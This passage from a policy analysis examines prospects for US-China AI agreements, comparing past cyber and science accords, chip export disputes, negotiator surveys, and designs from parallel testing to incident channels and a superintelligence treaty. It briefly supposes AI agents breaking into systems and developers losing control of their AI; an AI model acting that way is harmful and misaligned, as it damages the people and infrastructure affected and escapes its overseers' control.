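Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the pledge to win credit for a shift it was already making from noisy military hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept the promise while relations were good and lost interest once Trump imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese technology companies. Burke adds that Xi may have seen the pledge as a personal one to Obama that ended with his presidency. The 2017 reaffirmation is only weak evidence against that idea, because repeating a promise is easy.

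The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, but in both of Segal and Laskai's accounts, the threat of sanctions affected what China said more reliably than what it later did. The Shenzhen understanding on "major" military operations, as Scott Bessent described it, has a similar weakness because nobody has defined "major".

### A science agreement that lasted

Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, the month the two countries established diplomatic relations. It sets the terms for joint projects between government agencies, including who owns the results. In one of the best-known projects, American and Chinese researchers followed nearly 250,000 women in China and found in the 1990s that folic acid prevents serious birth defects.

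The US-China science and technology agreement outlasted Beijing's killing of protesters in 1989, the American bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. The two governments usually renewed it every five years. But in 2023, House Republicans asked the State Department to let it expire, arguing that China could use joint research to strengthen its military. The Biden administration agreed to two six-month extensions while it negotiated changes, and the agreement lapsed in August 2024.

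The two governments renewed their science and technology agreement on 13 December 2024, five weeks before Trump took office, and backdated the new five-year term to August. It now covers only basic research and adds rules on sharing data and protecting researchers. It also excludes critical and emerging technologies, which American officials said included AI, and leaving AI out helped scientific cooperation survive.

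| | Cyber agreement, 2015 | Science agreement, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Forbids commercial hacking | Sets terms for joint research |
| Who benefits | Mainly American companies | Agencies and scientists in both countries |
| How easily a breach shows | Often hidden, and depends on intent | Partners soon notice missing data or a stalled project |
| What happened when relations worsened | Hacking returned | Short extensions, a lapse and a narrower renewal |

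The comparison is a little unfair to the cyber agreement, because governments can much more easily keep an agreement that allows cooperation than one that forbids something they want to do. An AI agreement to exchange testing methods would resemble the science agreement, while one to limit dangerous models would resemble the cyber agreement.

### The trade truce and rare earths

Before 2025 the United States could tighten chip controls with little fear of a painful Chinese response. In 2025 China showed that it could restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply.

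China began requiring licenses for some rare-earth exports in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs. Chinese participants in a Track 2 dialogue that October described the year's controls as a response to American limits on chips and chipmaking equipment. American participants acknowledged that the controls were hurting their country's semiconductor and defense industries, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

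The dispute nearly stopped the leaders from meeting. In late September 2025 Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October Beijing announced much broader rare-earth controls, and a day later Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff and said he saw no reason to meet Xi. They still met in Busan on 30 October, and each side suspended its latest measures for a year. Paul Triolo writes in DigiChina that both sides also pledged not to take steps the other would see as a major escalation, especially on chips and rare earths.

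During the truce, which now runs to 10 January 2027, each side kept its ability to hurt the other. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House announced that China would address American concerns about rare earths, but the Chinese accounts did not mention them. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* suggests Beijing wanted to keep its bargaining power.

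At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi also agreed to create boards of trade and investment. Liu writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that the trade board seems designed for uncontroversial goods and leaves out advanced chips, AI and Taiwan. She thinks standing boards are worth more than promised purchases because the boards give officials a regular place to bargain, while China can delay or quietly revise the purchases.

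Liu also finds that the two governments mean different things by "strategic stability", their phrase for the relationship. Washington usually means lowering risk, while Beijing includes respect for China's "core interests", above all Taiwan, which Xi called the most important issue between the two countries. The White House left Taiwan out of its summary of the summit. Beijing could therefore see a large arms sale or another high-profile visit as breaking a promise that Washington doesn't think it made.

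### H200 chips that Beijing hesitated to buy

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is less powerful than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but better than anything Nvidia could previously sell in China. By the Beijing summit, Washington had approved sales to Chinese AI companies, but Beijing was holding them up.

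Lizzi Lee explains in DigiChina that leading Chinese AI companies wanted Nvidia's chips, particularly for work that Chinese chips couldn't yet do well. Security officials worried that buying them would prolong China's dependence on American technology. Aidan Powers-Riggs adds in the same forum that the sales would also tie China more closely to Taiwan, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips.

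Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne. That suggests the security officials largely won the argument, but orders may also have been low because some Chinese companies were already using more powerful American chips in data centers abroad and had less need for H200s at home.

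### The chip rule of 16 November

Washington moved to close off those data centers as Trump was leaving for Asia to meet Xi. The Commerce Department issued a rule requiring companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licenses for the most advanced chips. It wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls by renting computing power abroad, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule followed reports that the department had overlooked the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reported that allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive also increased scrutiny of whether Washington was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China.

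Beijing's response was angry but limited. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion", said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings and promised unspecified measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the rule appeared, and the leaders discussed AI.

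Beijing had several possible reasons not to cancel the meeting. China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit and would have embarrassed itself by cancelling, and the truce still had two months to run. The Straits Times report also notes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology just before such meetings, so Chinese officials may have discounted the rule as a tactic. Beijing could still retaliate later.

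The rule also shows how hard it is for Washington to keep the two subjects apart. Bessent leads the AI talks from the Treasury, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department writes the chip rules. After the summit, Bessent played down his differences with Lutnick, but Beijing has no reason to care which department harmed its companies.

### Should chips be part of AI talks?

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on progress on another. MacCarthy and Schonander argue in Brookings that governments should avoid it by keeping export controls out of talks on AI risk. Washington could then tighten or loosen its controls without reopening the safety discussion. Chris McGuire, who wants tighter controls, agrees that they should stay out of the talks.

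MacCarthy and Schonander also apply the rule to the United States, which they say should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models. They reject giving China better chips in return for restricting its open-weight models. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, would leave export controls to the economic talks that already cover them.

The argument for linking chips to AI talks is that chips may be the only thing Washington can offer that Beijing values enough to accept serious limits. A promise to share American safety research is a poor substitute for computing power. In the invented numbers below, neither country would make its concession alone, but both gain if they make them together.

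| Agreement | Value to Washington | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese safety limits only | +3 | −2 |
| American chip sales only | −2 | +3 |
| Both together | +1 | +1 |

The package is also more likely to collapse than a separate safety agreement. Suppose each subject has an independent 20 percent chance every year of a crisis that ends cooperation on it. A separate safety agreement would then have an 80 percent chance of lasting the year, while a package that collapsed whenever either subject had a crisis would have only a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8).

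Tying a benefit to a concession can fail even when the other side wants the benefit. In 1974 Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975, and emigration that year was well under half its 1973 level. Soviet leaders had been quietly letting more people leave but would not accept a public American condition.

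The H200 sales suggest that offering chips may not win Chinese concessions. Beijing was reluctant to take these second-tier chips even when Washington attached no AI safety terms to them. It might respond to an offer of better chips or a lasting change in export controls, but the ban Congress is considering would rule out the best chips.

For modest steps, keeping AI talks separate from bargaining over chips has a better record than linking the two. China accepted the AI Dialogue and the incident channel without any published concession on chips. Washington had licensed H200 sales by then, but no public evidence connects the decisions. Separation has no comparable record for binding limits on AI development, which China seems unlikely to accept without getting something in return.

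The Geneva talks showed that Washington alone can't guarantee that AI talks stay separate from trade. He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles the trade truce, also led the first round of the AI Dialogue, so if the truce collapses, the two governments' AI negotiators could stop speaking to each other.

### What helped agreements last

The most durable arrangements gave both countries benefits they would lose by ending them. If the science agreement ended, for example, scientists on both sides would lose projects. Beijing lost little by dropping military and drug talks in 2022 because Washington wanted them more. After the next dispute over Taiwan, Beijing could easily suspend an AI dialogue that mostly addressed American worries, but it would have more to lose if the talks regularly gave Chinese officials useful warnings about software flaws.

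Routine work by career officials also helps, especially if they don't need a leader's permission each time. The Soviet Union walked out of nuclear arms talks with the United States in late 1983. The following July, with those talks still suspended, the two governments agreed to upgrade their hotline to send maps and documents. Both wanted it to work in a crisis, and technicians tested it every hour. Sedney's experience with the Chinese military shows that testing alone isn't enough. The officials who answer also need authority to pass on a warning and act on it while relations are bad.

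Clear terms matter most for promises of restraint. Whether a theft violated the cyber agreement depended on its purpose, which outsiders could rarely prove. A promise to report any break-in by a company's AI agent within a day would be easier to judge because it doesn't depend on intent, though a government could still hide the break-in.

The science agreement's fixed renewal date gave critics a chance to end it and negotiators a chance to change its terms. The cyber agreement had no such date, and officials had not settled the line between commercial and military spying when the accusations began. Regular renewal can save an agreement by narrowing it, as it did in 2024. But if negotiators narrow an AI agreement, they may first drop the parts that matter most for safety.

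## Which windows have analysts named, and what could be agreed in them?

Analysts have been predicting windows for a US-China agreement on AI since at least 2025, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions. They used the word "window" in different ways. Some expected both governments to become willing to agree. Others warned that too many companies and individuals would soon have powerful models for an agreement to keep working. Both could be right, since leaders may become more willing to sign limits just as those limits become harder to enforce.

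### Predictions made in 2025

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher who later became a lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that there was "currently no path" to global governance of advanced AI. He thought narrow windows might open later, and that the United States would be most likely to use them if it already had rules that worked at home.

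Ball was right about 2025. When an opening came in May 2026, American companies could still decline government testing, and the leaders agreed to talk but not on any rules. That fits his warning, though Beijing might have refused anything stronger no matter how good the American rules were.

In August 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research organization, called for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" to begin right away, because cooperation would not develop on its own. The American and Chinese leaders did not agree to resume official talks for another nine months, and Claude Mythos and a series of trade summits probably did more to bring about that agreement than careful preparation. Brundage and Werner more accurately suggested that Trump's liking for direct bargains might create "unexpected openings" with Beijing, as it did in 2026.

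That November, Kevin Werbach made the most detailed prediction. He named frontier safety as an area where cooperation could continue from the Biden years, and four more areas that Trump's policies had opened up.

| Area | Why Werbach thought it promising | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI safety | Both countries fear accidents and misuse | AI Dialogue and a planned incident channel |
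| Open-weight models | Both governments supported them | No joint work, and both considered restrictions |
| Governments' own use of AI | Both use tools such as facial recognition | None |
| Testing | Both already had official programs | Bessent expected an exchange of methods |
| New kinds of regulation | Both were experimenting | None |

The only area that produced an agreement was the one Werbach had carried over from Biden. He gave no dates, so the other four could still produce agreements, but open-weight models have become a source of conflict. As he also noted, many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, are valuable to militaries and spies, and neither country is likely to give them up. That limit still applies.

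### Predictions made in 2026

Shortly before the Beijing summit, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) expected Trump to seek sales of beef, Boeing aircraft and soybeans, and Beijing to press him on trade, technology and Taiwan. The committee thought a comprehensive agreement was unlikely, and none was reached. It did not list AI safety among either side's aims, but the leaders agreed to an AI dialogue.

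RAND planned for an opening but did not predict one. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a paper in which RAND argues that the United States benefits from keeping the option of working with China later, and proposes five ways to do so. The description appeared on 5 May, about ten days before the summit ended. An opening did come suddenly, as RAND had assumed it could, but officials had almost no time to use the advice.

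Three days after the summit, Xiao Junyong, a law professor in Beijing, warned of a "narrowing window" in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026). He feared that armed drones and underwater vehicles could start a nuclear crisis before anyone had time to intervene. He wanted the two countries to ban autonomous nuclear weapons and set up channels for managing accidents with unmanned vehicles. (He is not the Xiao at Tsinghua University who helps run unofficial talks.)

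The governments have adopted neither proposal, although the incident channel is a related idea. The political window did not narrow that year, since two more summits followed. Xiao worried that military technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and the summits did little to change that.

In July the American writer Robert Wright predicted a "coming US-China rapprochement" in NonZero. He expected the AI talks, which he understood to be mainly about cybersecurity, to grow naturally if the two countries could sustain them without disruption. They grew at first, as the leaders added the incident channel by September and were at least discussing military decisions by November. But the round of talks due by November apparently did not happen. Wright also thinks narrow safety deals will not be enough without deep economic, cultural and scientific ties, and there is much less sign of those.

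Charlie Andrade's student essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a runner-up for the Jimmy Carter Prize, gives the clearest argument against delay. Andrade counts about two dozen frontier laboratories in the two countries, most with close ties to the state, so governments could call in the heads of all of them. By comparison, tariffs on China had to work on some 50,000 exporters, and many companies moved their supply chains. As Chinese companies sell abroad and open-weight models spread, Andrade expects AI to become equally hard to control. The argument is plausible, but its forecast that rules might not hold in five years can't be checked until about 2031.

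These predictions are hard to score because most are worded as things that "may" happen, and none includes a probability. The broad expectation that Trump might deal with Beijing on AI has done well, but predictions about what the two governments would agree on have done worse. Nobody predicted the event that mattered most, the announcement of a single American model.

### What former negotiators think is feasible

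Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, the former American diplomat, surveyed two groups with experience of such talks about what could succeed. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people who work on AI safety in unofficial dialogues.

Each person rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, once for feasibility and once for value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress, given all the ways such talks can fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

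Both groups thought the topics were valuable, but they differed on what was possible. The former officials gave a better than even chance to only two topics, reducing nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

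- AI that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- Controls on models' biological abilities
- Use of AI by non-state actors
- Nuclear risk

Software flaws are not on this list, even though the former officials thought progress on them was likely. Kimmel notes that such progress would need close cooperation. This is because a government that tells its rival about a flaw also gives up a way to spy on that rival.

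Thirteen people can't show what American negotiators in general believe. Kimmel found the seven former officials through his professional contacts, and the second group through contacts and referrals, so people who think like him may be overrepresented. Even if he had picked the officials at random and five of the seven shared a view, the share of all such officials who hold it could be anywhere from 29 to 96 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). If one official changed a rating from 2 to 5, the group's average would rise by 0.43 points, which could easily move a topic across the halfway mark.

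The unofficial group's optimism is also weaker evidence than it looks. The same six people rated all twelve topics, so one optimistic participant would have raised every average. The negotiators were all American, so Beijing's view of what is feasible is missing.

The survey is still useful as a collection of informed opinions. People who had sat through failed talks doubted most of the agenda, but were less doubtful about the one subject on which the two countries had already agreed, in Lima. Their answers on that subject may reflect the past agreement more than a forecast.

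Perry World House's November project announcement, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), also suggests that agreements may be easier where AI and nuclear weapons meet than elsewhere in either field. Ordinary nuclear diplomacy was doing badly. New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement, and that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document. Perry World House is part of the University of Pennsylvania, where Kimmel also has a fellowship, so its view may not be fully independent of Kimmel's.

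### What the two countries' documents have in common

Another way to choose topics is to start from what both countries already say. Siddiqui and colleagues studied 44 policy and company documents and found the strongest overlap on unreliable systems, telling users how a system works, using AI to improve safety, and consulting outside experts. They found moderate overlap on dangerous abilities and testing models.

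The researchers recommended different forums for different subjects. Government talks would cover dangerous abilities, stolen models and non-state actors. Standards bodies would handle reliability, and companies would work on labeling AI-generated content. Unofficial dialogues would discuss newer ideas, such as registering models or setting thresholds for computing power.

| Topic | Kimmel's survey | Siddiqui and colleagues | Public result by early December 2026 |
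|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | Former officials thought it feasible | No separate category for nuclear command | Lima pledge |
| Software flaws | Former officials thought it feasible | Both countries want AI to help find threats | No agreement |
| Help with building weapons | Among the four leaders | Moderate overlap on dangerous abilities | No agreement |
| Non-state actors | Among the four leaders | Recommended for government talks | Bessent described a protocol, still unpublished |
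| Reliability | Not among the four leaders | Strong overlap | Left to standards bodies |

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kimmel took some of his twelve topics from Siddiqui and colleagues. The studies also measure different things. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that similar wording doesn't show that a subject is worth discussing at a summit. Engineers can work on reliability, for example, without the presidents.

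The two countries can also use the same words but test for different things. A Chinese institute's safety test included questions about hazardous chemicals, but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order focused on how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon builder could already find. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a chemical, while an American tester would want to know whether someone could get around the refusal.

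### Parallel action without bargaining

In the least demanding design, each government would do what it already thinks wise. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings. Neither country would test a model or hold one back because the other had promised to do so. Their experts would meet regularly to compare how they test models for cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors that could damage power grids or other infrastructure. They might also contact each other between meetings about urgent problems.

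This needs very little domestic approval. A president can tell critics that he gave nothing away, and a later dispute over chips would not break a deal. The Lima pledge worked this way.

Parallel action can't get either country to make a sacrifice. If the US government fears that China will gain ground while an American company tests its model, learning about Chinese testing methods won't ease that fear. Kimmel also reports the hawks' complaint that both governments may want to talk without acting, since a meeting makes each look responsible and can delay binding rules.

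The design therefore depends heavily on domestic law. If Congress required testing in 2027, American officials would have actual testing practices to compare with China's, as Ball recommended. Without such a law, the exchange could become a series of presentations.

### Rules for a crisis

Crisis rules go further because each government promises to do something specific when an incident happens, such as report a break-in by an AI agent within a day or keep an official on duty who can answer. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

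In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which barred their ships from aiming guns at each other or simulating attacks. Their officers met every year to discuss violations. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet. The American and Chinese militaries signed memoranda on air and sea encounters in 2014, but dangerous encounters continued, and the rules helped only as far as commanders wanted to follow them.

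Crisis rules have moderate political requirements. They don't need a treaty, but security agencies must be willing to admit some failures to a rival, and both governments must agree on a list of incidents. The leaders have already approved the channel, so officials could write the list without another political decision as large as that one. Crisis rules therefore seem the most promising next step, though no evidence yet shows that Beijing wants detailed rules.

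### Staged limits leading to a halt

The most ambitious proposals would slow or stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it and begin as the only members of its executive council.

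The treaty limits training by the number of calculations it uses:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the treaty's maximum. Biden's executive order set a threshold a hundred times higher than the treaty's, at 10²⁶, and only required companies to report training runs above it. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also forbid some research, because better methods could produce dangerous models with less computing.

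Scher and colleagues propose reaching this point in stages. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. A halt by the two countries alone might last only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, so most of the world would need to join the treaty. Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap between American and Chinese documents on controlling the inputs to AI, which is a bad sign for a treaty that relies on controlling chips.

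AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which action by Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* compares the plan to an arms control deal and contrasts it with a complete and permanent pause. Research on keeping AI under control would continue during the slowdown.

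Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Rodriguez and Cox report that he argues Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing American progress would slow China's too. His early steps include tracking chips and making companies use, for example, 80 percent of their computing to serve customers and 20 percent for research. The United States could start without Beijing's agreement, but a president would have to take the largest domestic risk before knowing whether China would follow.

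Kimmel doubts that Beijing would accept Plan A, which it may see as containment in disguise.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that each side must be confident enough that the other is also holding back. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust.

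An example with invented numbers shows where the disagreement lies. Each cell gives the value to one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Inspections could raise a government's confidence past that point. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better at every value of *p*, and the deal would need penalties as well. The argument therefore depends on whether a government thinks winning the race alone would be better than both sides holding back. People who expect the winner to lose control of its AI will say no, while people who expect it to dominate the world economy may say yes.

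An ineffective pause could also do damage. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that it could use up political support and the leader's advantage while computing power keeps accumulating, and that AI might then advance even faster. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown would probably be better than none.

Staged limits would need both leaders to believe in a danger that Trump has publicly dismissed. They would also need new American law or a treaty, and inspectors in both countries. Those conditions are unlikely to all be met soon without a severe shock.

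### The political calendar

**Miami, mid-December 2026.** Trump and Xi next meet at the G20 summit. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that by July Washington had already cut back the G20's agenda and was presenting the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet. The trade truce expires less than four weeks after the summit, so both have a reason to avoid a quarrel.

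They could publish a common text on military AI, set a date for the overdue round of the AI Dialogue, or give officials a deadline for the list of incidents. All three are small enough to settle in a few weeks. The argument against Miami is that tariffs will take up most of the meeting, and Congress may pass a ban on advanced chip sales around the same time. A wider G20 text is less likely. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

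**The new Congress, January 2027.** During its two-year term, House Democrats could fund staff for the incident channel and pass a testing law. They may also investigate Trump's dealings with Xi, and they may not want to help a Republican president achieve a diplomatic success. Congress is therefore more likely to strengthen the American side of parallel action than to approve a large deal.

**The next Party Congress** is expected in autumn 2027. Xi met an American president within a month after each of the last two, in November 2017 and November 2022. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that he has more freedom for diplomacy once the leadership appointments are over. In August 2022, two months before a Party Congress, Beijing suspended its military and climate talks with Washington, although the immediate reason was Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

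The Congress could also replace the people who run the talks. He Lifeng, who led the first AI Dialogue for China, will be 72 by then. The usual retirement age is 68, though Xi has made exceptions. A successor would need time to learn the subject and gain authority.

**The American election, November 2028.** During a campaign, opponents can easily attack concessions to China. The Soviet brigade in Cuba became a crisis 14 months before the 1980 election. Fourteen months before the 2028 election is September 2027, close to the Party Congress. Taiwan also elects a president in January 2028, which could start a new dispute.

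The weeks after the vote might be better. Both the Lima pledge and the narrower science agreement came between the 2024 election and Trump's inauguration. But neither required much of the next president, who could have dropped a larger promise. Trump's reputation as a hawk would also no longer protect a deal once he left office.

| Date | Main opportunity | Main obstacle | Most plausible result (a judgment) |
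|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | A leaders' meeting | Tariffs and chips | A date or a short common text |
| From January 2027 | Testing law and funding | Hostility to Trump's China policy | Better American preparation |
| After the Party Congress | Xi has settled his appointments | New officials and an American campaign | Renewed or wider talks |
| After the 2028 election | A president with no voters to face | The successor may reverse it | Another parallel statement |

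On this reading, the best period for detailed negotiation runs from the Miami meeting to about the summer of 2027, before politics in both capitals becomes more difficult. An accident or a collapse of the truce could easily make that estimate wrong.

### AI forecasts as a deadline

AI could advance too fast for this calendar. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Earlier, even its forecaster with the shortest timelines had given only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. The project also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

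If the forecast is right, Plan A's schedule is already late. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal, and Kokotajlo's interview discusses a president deciding in 2028 or 2029 whether to seek one. By then, AI systems might be doing most of the work of building their successors.

A treaty would be hard to finish by that deadline. The United States and Russia began negotiating New START in the spring of 2009, and the Senate approved it about 20 months later. At that pace, if talks began in January 2027, the Senate would not approve a treaty until September 2028, in the last weeks of an American election campaign. The test ban of 1963 was negotiated much faster, but the negotiators already had a draft, which is the best argument for writing treaties such as Scher and colleagues' before anyone is ready to sign them.

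The forecast is uncertain. It changed a lot in a short time, and its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one laboratory. Its political effect is also uncertain, because a president who expects the decisive year to be 2027 might hurry to make a deal or might refuse to slow down so close to it.

The three designs would lose value at different rates. A limit on training is most useful before the dangerous system exists, and a fixed limit weakens as better methods get more out of the same computing. A list of incidents to report would remain useful afterward, and might matter more once AI agents could do serious damage within hours. Officials who take the 2027 forecast seriously therefore have reason to finish the incident channel's rules first, even if they think a much larger agreement is necessary.
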